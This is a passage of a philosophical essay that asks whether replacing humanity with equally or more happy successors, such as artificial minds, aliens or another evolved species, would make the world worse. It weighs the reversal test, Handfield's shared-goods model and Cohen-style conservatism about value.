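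Finneron-Burns discusses a case in which the successors' values are less open to doubt. Everyone transfers their mind to a computer that preserves their memories, skills, values and consciousness. Art and science continue, and the uploaded minds live longer and feel no physical pain. If uploading preserves each person, nobody has died, but humanity has still ended by her definition because no human bodies are left. A reader who suspects that an uploaded mind is not the original person, or that it has no experiences, might hesitate to agree that nothing is lost. But if a reader fully accepts that the people survive and are conscious, and still thinks the world is worse, neither these doubts nor the way humanity ended explains that judgment.

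### The reversal test

Bias might explain the verdicts without showing that species-neutrality is false. Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) uses "status quo bias" only for irrational preferences. It cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose what they already had and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

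The reversal test applies when someone thinks it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction. We ask whether they think a change in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they do, they must explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Bostrom and Ord use the example of human intelligence. Many people oppose raising it, but few would want to lower it, and it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the best amount. If those who oppose both changes can't give a good reason for preferring the present level, we should suspect status quo bias.

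One can answer the challenge by arguing that evolution may have found the best level, or that the change itself may be too costly or too risky. For example, Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might do no good overall, because our buildings, clothes and vehicles suit our present height.

To apply the test to a handover, suppose much happier artificial minds already live on Earth, and somebody proposes that they stop reproducing and leave the planet to a new human population. They have an obvious reason to refuse, since the humans would have worse lives. Humans asked to make way for the happier minds cannot give this reason, so a reader who thinks both groups should refuse must be relying on something other than the welfare of whoever comes next.

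The two judgements contradict each other if the reader means that both handovers would make the world worse and that only the resulting populations matter. The first implies that a world of happier minds is better than a human world, and the second implies the opposite. To avoid the contradiction, the reader has to appeal to something else, such as the harm done during the change, each group's right to stay, or the value of what already exists.

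The test is less decisive here than in the case of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord designed it for quantities that can go up or down, but every member of a technological civilisation on Earth is currently human, so the human share is already 100% and can only fall. If a larger human share were always better, it would be no coincidence that the current share is the best one. They also say that the test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, and replacing an entire species is about as large as a change can be.

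A mixed population avoids the first problem. Suppose that half of Earth's people have always been human and half artificial, that all are equally happy, and that each generation can choose the proportions of the next without harming anyone. A reader who would keep that world half human and ours entirely human seems to prefer whatever proportion already exists. The preference can't be for variety, because someone who valued variety would want to add some artificial minds to our world. A reader who would make the mixed world entirely human prefers humans, and bias towards what already exists does not explain that preference.

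Bostrom and Ord also describe a Double Reversal Test. A poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy restores their intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. They argue that the therapy would therefore probably have been good even if there had never been any poison.

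We could try something similar with successors. Suppose that a disease halves human births and people create artificial children to make up the difference. When the disease disappears, most people might not want the artificial population to die out. But this would be weak evidence that creating artificial children would have been good without the disease. By then those children would have friends, families and plans of their own, so people might want to keep them out of loyalty to those particular individuals.

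### Bias or attachment?

The same problem arises for humans who refuse to make way. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had. This looks like status quo bias, but the students might quickly have become attached to their gifts. Bostrom and Ord accept that such an attachment need not be irrational, but add that someone making an ethical judgement should not merely report what they happen to like.

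A person who refuses to let humanity end may likewise be attached to it without being biased. If the happier minds would also refuse to make way for humans, each group may have a reason to prefer its own future simply because it is its own. Their refusals would show that who already lives on Earth affects what they want, but not whether it should. Either way, the value of the outcomes could still be species-neutral.

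Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational, and that failing the reversal test is only fallible evidence of irrational bias. He gives the example of the biblical Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. The new children don't make the result better than if the first ones had lived. Nebel draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. *Against Conservatism About Value* rejects this view as status quo bias presented as a theory.

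That could be true, but people would also favour existing things if there were good reason to preserve them, so the tendency alone doesn't settle which side is right. Job's children are also an imperfect comparison for a voluntary handover, because they already existed and died early, while the future humans who would have no place after a handover do not exist yet. A defender of the status quo has to say what existing thing the last generation would be giving up, such as a culture, a family line or the species itself.

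### Checking the explanations against the four cases

The table shows how much resistance each explanation would lead us to expect.

| Case | Objection to how humanity ends | Doubt about the successors | Bias towards what exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another species evolves instead | None, since nobody dies or grieves | Little, if they seem enough like us | Some, since our history is the actual one |
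| Neanderthals | Some, for any harm along the way | None, since we are the successors | None, since the replacement has already happened |
| Benevolent aliens | Strong, if they remove us without our consent | Some, if we distrust their judgement or kindness | Strong |
| Painless handover | Strong if somebody kills us, little if everyone agrees | Strong, whether or not anyone is killed | Strong, whether or not anyone is killed |

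An objection to killing explains why people find a voluntary handover less terrible than a massacre, which bias toward our own species can't explain alone. Doubt about consciousness explains why someone might accept the alien settlers but not artificial minds, and it fits with interviewees' refusal to believe that human-like robots were conscious. Bias explains how someone can be content that we replaced the Neanderthals but appalled that anything might replace us. We would also expect a biased person to feel some regret at the thought of another species evolving in our place, so a reader who feels none is probably not relying on bias alone.

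Together, the three explanations could account for almost any set of answers, which makes species-neutrality too easy to defend. A defender should say in advance what change to a case would end a particular person's resistance. If the person objects to killing, the resistance should disappear when everyone freely chooses to have no children. If the person doubts that the successors are conscious, better evidence of consciousness should weaken it.

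Some people might still object to the handover while accepting that everyone had agreed to it, nobody was grieving and the successors were certainly happy. They might also want the mixed population to become entirely human, and insist that this would make the world better and not merely suit their own attachments. None of the three explanations accounts for their view.

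## Explanations of the verdicts that limit species-neutrality

People may have good reasons to object even to a happy, voluntary handover. The last humans might lose something if nobody carried on what they had begun. Humanity might also be worth keeping simply because it already exists, or because it has a value that its successors would lack. If so, people might reasonably resist a world of successors whose lives are as good as ours, and that world might even be worse.

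### Heirs, strangers and no one

Many people feel dismay at the thought that humanity might end soon. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) compares this to the dismay of a couple who planned to have children and discover that they can't. People commit themselves to research, political movements and institutions that can fully succeed only if others continue them, so the last generation would achieve less than it had hoped.

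In Scheffler's infertility scenario, no woman has given birth for more than 25 years and the last humans are growing old. He expects that many people would become despondent if they knew extinction was imminent. Yet we all expect to die ourselves, and most of us still find plenty to care about. In a passage that Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes, he concludes that in one respect the survival of the human race matters more to us than our own.

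Handfield, in *A good exit*, turns these ideas into a simple model:

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *w*ᵢ is the welfare of generation *i*, and *n* is the number of generations there will ever be. The private goods *p*ᵢ are those a generation produces and enjoys itself. The shared goods *s*ᵢ(*n*) come from later generations that take part in its projects. A generation can therefore benefit itself by having children who will continue what it started.

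Handfield adds that if an unrelated species of aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to produce the achievements we hope for from our descendants, this would contribute nothing to our welfare. Our heirs' achievements must be culturally continuous with ours, but the heirs need not belong to our biological species. He suggests refining the model so that shared goods vary with the strength of that connection.

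Suppose the last human generation has private goods worth 80, and its projects would add 20 if human heirs continued them. Artificial heirs raised by humans would continue most of these projects, adding 16. The total welfare of everyone who lives later is 1,000, whatever kind of beings they are.

| Who follows the last humans | Last humans' private goods | Last humans' shared goods | Last humans' welfare | Later beings' welfare | Total |
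|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human heirs | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Artificial heirs | 80 | 16 | 96 | 1,000 | 1,096 |
| Strangers | 80 | 0 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| No one | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

For the last humans, having strangers follow them is no better than having no one. But on the total view, the strangers make up for 98% of what the world loses if no one follows, and strangers who were 2% happier would make up for all of it. So someone who says they would take no comfort in aliens inheriting the Earth may be right about their own welfare, but wrong if they conclude that the world would be no better for it.

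None of this refutes species-neutrality, which compares outcomes that are alike in everything except the kind of being. The first three rows differ in how well the last humans' lives go. If artificial heirs continued human projects as fully as human heirs would, their row would match the first. But under the model, equally happy successors don't make the outcome equally good unless they are also our heirs or something else makes up for the loss.

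Lenman doubts that the loss of shared goods gives an impartial reason to postpone extinction. Every species dies out eventually, so some generation has to be the last, and from an impersonal standpoint it makes no obvious difference which one. Handfield replies that each generation would benefit from having another after it. The people who end up last have no complaint about the postponement, since they would not have existed without it.

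Lenman's point is weaker when strangers replace us. If humanity has heirs, its projects break off once, when the last heirs die. If strangers take over, human projects break off now and the strangers' own projects break off later, which disappoints two generations instead of one. The case of the alien settlers is an exception, because if humans recovered, the travellers would die in space and their projects would end. Either way, one people's projects are cut short, although far more humans than travellers would suffer the loss.

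Handfield assumes that others must continue our projects for a long time, but not forever. He observes that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, this would threaten his projects more than Plato's. Successors who carried on our work for a few thousand years and then lost interest might therefore supply most of the shared goods.

Shared goods can also be negative. Handfield suggests that if later generations destroyed our greatest art and replaced it with kitsch, our own lives might go worse. We might then have a partial reason to prefer that such people never exist, even if they would be happy and the world would be better with them in it. He thinks this is unlikely, because culture rarely changes so sharply between generations, and people with practices so hateful to us might not be our cultural descendants. Such a break is easier to imagine with artificial successors, since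 people could build them within one generation and might not raise them as their children.

On this model, there is no loss of this kind when another species evolves instead, but the model implies that the last Neanderthals lost something if they had projects that nobody took up. The DNA that survives in many people today doesn't make up for this, but the loss is smaller if modern humans learned some of the Neanderthals' skills or stories. Williams's alien managers might reduce our shared goods without ending our species, by abolishing the customs we hoped to pass on. If they removed us, the loss would depend on whether they continued anything of ours. In a voluntary handover to artificial minds, much would depend on how people brought them up.

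### Evolving into a new species

*Homo sapiens* could also become extinct by evolving into another species, without a last generation. Over 200,000 years, or about 8,000 generations, our descendants might change so much that they could not have had children with us. Yet every child along the way would have learned to speak from older people, and every scientist would have built on earlier science.

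Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in humans evolving into a new species, and takes this as a sign that people do not care about the species itself. She also expects the new species to have greater capacities than ours because of how evolution works. That is doubtful, since natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and she mentions Bostrom's worry that humans might evolve to be numerous but unintelligent. But if our distant descendants were as capable as we are, few people would grieve that they belonged to a different species.

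*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) describes a case, recounted by Finneron-Burns, in which human generations follow one another but no culture is passed on. Each generation starts from scratch and does not know that earlier generations existed. Frick says that the human species survives in this case, but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

These examples suggest that cultural descent matters more than membership of a species. But in slow evolution our descendants inherit both our genes and our culture, so we can't use that case to work out which inheritance reassures us. We can separate the two by imagining futures in which our successors inherit only one. In the first, a new species descends from us, but a long dark age destroys every trace of our languages, science and music. In the second, an unrelated species lives alongside us for centuries, goes to our schools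 and joins our orchestras, then carries on after we die out without children. A reader who finds the second future less sad cares more about culture than about biological descent.

### Unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because human history has been exciting and includes unfinished long-term endeavours. He did not think the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them, and he regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference.

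Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, looks for a reason for this preference that other people could share. He distinguishes the value of continuing an activity from the value of making progress towards a goal. Art can go on indefinitely, but it has no clear goal. Picasso is supposed to have said after seeing the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science aims to understand nature systematically, so it could end before it was complete. Knutzen argues that it would be good to complete such valuable projects already under way, or at least to bring them closer to completion.

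He thinks this value is separate from welfare, so discovering a unified theory of all physical forces would be meaningful even if it made nobody happier. He considers the objection that this is as pointless as arranging people with lights into a beautiful pattern visible only from space, when nobody will ever see it and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. He replies that science is different because it pursues something worth having, and the people who take part can find meaning in it.

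Lenman denies that human history has a shape that extinction could spoil. In a passage Handfield quotes, he says that if human beings go on for countless millennia, our time will seem to have been the childhood of the species, but if we disappear tomorrow, it will seem to have been its old age. This is a good objection to treating humanity as a person who might die young. It is less effective against Knutzen, who needs only some projects within history to have goals, as a half-finished map does, and doesn't need history as a whole to have a plot.

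Handfield also objects to valuing progress for its own sake. He thinks it would be a mistake to give up any substantial achievement merely so that achievement could keep rising for longer. Knutzen can agree, because he values getting closer to a worthwhile goal, however long it takes.

It is less clear who may finish the work. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they never see. He writes of future human beings carrying the baton, but the comparison doesn't seem to require the runners to be human. An artificial physicist who had studied Einstein and Bohr could continue their work. Aliens who had developed their own physics would not be continuing it, so human physicists would not share in their success.

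However, Knutzen also says that we can find future achievements important whether or not we contribute to them. If all that mattered was that somebody understood nature, we would have no important scientific work left if aliens already had a complete physics. To explain why it would be bad if our own science stopped, a defender of his view would then have to say that completing what these particular people started has a value that cultural heirs could supply but strangers could not.

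This view supports Kagan's suggestion that replacing an existing humanity might involve a loss even if nothing would have been lost had another species evolved in our place. Knutzen says the reasons he describes arise only after a species has taken on projects with goals. Had humans never evolved, they would have left no science unfinished. The view also implies that the Neanderthals' disappearance was bad in this way only if they had such projects, and the archaeological evidence does not establish whether they did.

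The arrival of aliens or artificial minds might even speed up our science. If Williams's managers taught us the physics we were missing, they would complete one of our great projects, though we might feel cheated of the discovery. Blissful minds with no curiosity would leave our science unfinished if they replaced us, but artificial scientists who continued from where we stopped would not. The value of finishing projects would also give humanity no reason to continue once it had completed all its worthwhile ones. Knutzen accepts this limit, since he offers the view as only part of the explanation of why extinction would be bad.

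### Keeping what already exists

A defender of humanity could instead appeal to Cohen's bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something better could replace them. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), Cohen describes two attitudes behind this bias. We can value something as the particular thing it is, and not merely for the amount of value in it. We can also value something for its special relation to us, as people value a house their grandparents built. He also suggests, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything.

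Suppose a town has a beautiful old stone bridge, and an architect offers to replace it with a slightly more beautiful one. Cohen's bias favours keeping the old bridge. But if the town had no bridge and was choosing between the two designs, the bias would give it no reason to prefer the less beautiful one.

The same contrast explains why someone might oppose a handover but not mind if another species had evolved instead of humans. Humans exist now, so replacing them with happier minds means giving up something valuable, even if nobody dies early. Before any intelligent species evolved on Earth, there was no such species to preserve. If the descendants of raccoons had evolved intelligence first, Cohen's bias would now be a reason to keep them.

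Cohen's conservatives sometimes knowingly give up value to keep valuable things. They can therefore accept that a world of happier minds would contain more value but still refuse to bring it about. This position is consistent with species-neutrality about outcomes, but it blocks Shiller's inference from a better outcome to a reason for humans to step aside. Conservatives could also claim that losing a particular valuable thing makes the outcome worse, whatever replaces it. That claim would also be compatible with species-neutrality, provided that it applied equally to an existing alien civilisation.

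Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as non-absolute. In the earlier example, the Earth's resources would produce 60 units of welfare a year if humans used them and 90 if successors did. If we count existing value at 1.6 times its ordinary weight, the human future counts for 96, so we should decline the handover. But if the successors would produce 900 units, the same bias would not protect us. Protecting humanity from vastly happier minds would require a much greater weight, and it is hard to see how to choose one.

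In a voluntary handover, the existing thing to preserve must be something like humanity as a whole, because its future members don't exist yet. Finneron-Burns contrasts the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can preserve without making another sphinx, with a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. Humanity is like the forest, because preserving it requires new people.

Whether humanity survives a handover depends on who counts as a new member of it. If the oaks in a wood slowly give way to beeches, some people will say that the old wood is still there, and others will say that it has gone. Artificial children who grew up in human families and inherited human cultures might be a similar case. Someone who thinks of humanity as a culture could welcome them on Cohen's grounds, but someone who thinks of it as a biological species could not. Enhancement raises a similar problem,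 and *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) examines whether Cohen's bias gives us a reason not to use technology to change what human beings are like.

The most serious objection to Cohen's view is that it entrenches whatever came first. With a weight of 1.6, we should keep humans and forgo happier minds. But if the minds had come first, we should keep them, and nobody would suggest replacing them with less happy humans. Such a bias can protect a worse arrangement merely because it came earlier, a pattern that is suspicious under the reversal test. And if somebody wrongly replaced humanity with artificial minds, the bias would then favor keeping those minds over replacing them with humans again.

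A defender of Cohen can reply that we don't want to exchange our friends for better ones either, even though we would have loved different people if we had met them first. But friendship gives reasons only to the people in it. Cohen asks us to value a thing as the particular thing it is, and he thinks even a stranger with no ties to it has a reason to keep it. Our loyalty to friends doesn't show that strangers have such reasons.

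Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) offers a more modest explanation. Quigley argues that people become attached to valuable things in their lives, and even to things of fairly neutral value, and that breaking these attachments is painful. This gives us a reason to favour a thing that someone is attached to over a thing that nobody is. If this is the whole explanation, Cohen's bias adds little to the point about attachment and gives the last humans no reason to keep humanity going if they would be content to let it end.

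Followers of Cohen may also be responding to history. According to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), someone who judges acts by their results can explain many of his cases by treating historical significance as a source of final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Humanity has roughly 300,000 years of history, while newly built minds would have none of their own. A species that had evolved instead of us could have just as much history as we do, so this explanation also fits the difference between the two cases. But artificial minds who remembered and continued human history might share in its significance, and strangers could eventually build a long history.

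Cohen's view conflicts with Glasgow's argument when applied to the Neanderthals. If we should keep valuable things even when something better could replace them, then something valuable was probably lost when modern humans took over, however well we have lived since. Anyone who shares Cohen's attitude should reject the premise that nothing was lost, and should also see a loss when one alien species replaces another on a distant planet. People who see a loss only when humans are replaced are not following Cohen's general principle, though they may value humanity because of its relation to them. The principle also gives humans a reason to resist Williams's aliens, whether the aliens want to remove us or only to reform valuable customs, but not a reason to resist regardless of the consequences.

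### Does humanity have a value of its own?

Frick gives a different reason to keep humanity going. He thinks humanity itself has final value, and that we respond properly to this value by trying to sustain humanity. He bases the value on our capacities for complex language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our ability to create and appreciate art, music and science, and our sense of history.

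Frick calls these capacities unique, but other beings could have them. The species that evolved instead of us has them by stipulation, and Shiller's artificial minds could have them too. If any community with such capacities has final value, successors who had them would be worth as much as we are, so this view is species-neutral. The view would still give us a reason to reject a handover to minds that felt great pleasure but had no language, art or moral sense.

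Frick's defenders could say instead that the capacities explain why humanity is valuable without making it replaceable. A portrait may be valuable because of its brushwork, but another portrait with equally good brushwork would not make up for its destruction. On this interpretation, humanity is valuable as a particular thing, and Frick's view counts against a handover for the same reason as Cohen's. Frick also says that we can cherish something without wanting more instances of it. Someone who cherishes humanity therefore needn't want to create a second species with the same capacities, let alone give up humanity for it.

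Handfield doubts that the survival of a species is good in itself. He imagines two histories of humanity. In one, roughly as many people as live in New York exist at any time, and the species soon dies out. In the other, only about as many people as live in the English town of Swindon exist at any time, but the species lasts much longer. Every life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history, though he admits that it is hard to discuss such judgments without begging the question. His example is a better objection to valuing how long a species lasts than to valuing the survival of a species that already exists. A person can want an old friend to go on living without believing that long friendships are always better than short, intense ones.

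Finneron-Burns doesn't think capacities are enough, because she includes human bodies in her definition of humanity. But this definition can't support her view that intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction, since it implies only that humanity has ended in both cases. Two towns that have lost their cathedrals need not be equally badly off if one now has a great library on the site and the other an empty car park.

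The kinship with other humans that she appeals to does not obviously stop at our species. She notes that scientists can use "human" for any member of the genus *Homo*, but she uses it only for *Homo sapiens* because the other species are extinct. Yet if our descendants slowly evolved into a new species of *Homo*, most people would probably still feel that they were kin. The feeling seems to depend on descent and a shared way of life at least as much as on species.

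### How much could such a value weigh?

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to any view that gives humanity's existence a value beyond the welfare of future lives. His objection covers Frick's view and Scheffler's claim that we have reasons, independent of our attachments, to extend the chain of human generations. Fanciullo argues that any such value will conflict with the value of welfare, and that nobody can give a principled way to weigh the two.

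Suppose 1,000 more people will live if humanity survives. Each of their lives is either barely worth living, with a welfare of 1, or barely not worth living, with a welfare of −1. If all 1,000 are worth living, Fanciullo expects everyone he is arguing with to prefer survival to extinction. If none are, he expects even people who think humanity has additional value to prefer extinction. If they don't, he would make the lives worse until they do. Now suppose the good lives become bad ones, one at a time.

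If only welfare counts, survival stops being better than extinction when 500 of the lives are bad. If humanity's existence adds 100 units of value, the threshold rises to 550 bad lives, because 450 − 550 + 100 = 0. If it adds 300, the threshold is 650. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose one of these numbers over another.

A defender could say that survival is never better than extinction when total welfare is negative. The additional value would then make a difference only when exactly 500 lives were good and 500 were bad. Fanciullo replies that humanity's ultimate value would then amount to no more than the difference between a life barely worth living and one just short of that.

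Another defence is that the two outcomes are only imprecisely equal. In Parfit's example, neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. If they had been exactly equal, one more paper would have made Einstein the greater, but Parfit thinks it would not have. Similarly, a human future with 520 bad lives might be neither better nor worse than extinction, and so might one with 521. Fanciullo calls this coherent, but points out that some number of bad lives must still make survival definitely worse, and he thinks any choice of that number would be arbitrary too.

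He admits that this doesn't prove that humanity has no additional value, since there might be a correct weight that we cannot find. The same problem arises for anyone who values more than one thing. Most people believe that both justice and welfare matter, but nobody can say exactly how many headaches we would have to prevent to justify convicting an innocent person. The convenience of a precise theory is weak evidence that it is true.

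Fanciullo has since become more favourable to some of these views. His 2024 article used the label "conditional value views" for views on which humanity has additional value only if its members' total welfare is not negative, and argued that they faced serious problems. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), published in the January 2026 issue of *Philosophical Studies*, he distinguishes "conditional value views" from "outright value views". He concludes that the recent objections succeed against outright views but that many conditional views can avoid them entirely, though conditional views still face a challenge of their own.

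Neither set of objections was mainly about replacement, where a conditional value could matter much more. Suppose that humanity's existence adds 100 units of value as long as total human welfare is not negative. In the example of the 1,000 lives, this value would change the comparison with an empty Earth only if good and bad lives exactly balanced. But if the human future has a welfare of 1,000, its total value is 1,100, and successors without this added value would need a welfare above 1,100 for their future to be better. The condition prevents the added value from justifying a miserable human future, but humanity still has an advantage over moderately happier successors. There is no explanation of how large that advantage should be, such as whether successors should have to be 1%, 10% or 50% happier.

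If beings of any kind could have the additional value, the successors' future would gain the same 100 units, and species-neutrality would be true. Species-neutrality is false only if the value belongs to humans alone. In that case, an Earth where another species, such as the raccoons, evolved instead of us would be worse than ours, even if that species did everything we do and never displaced anyone. A reader who doesn't think the raccoons' Earth is worse therefore can't explain their objection to the handover by the special value of human lives. They would have to appeal to what humans have already begun, or to the fact that humans are already here.
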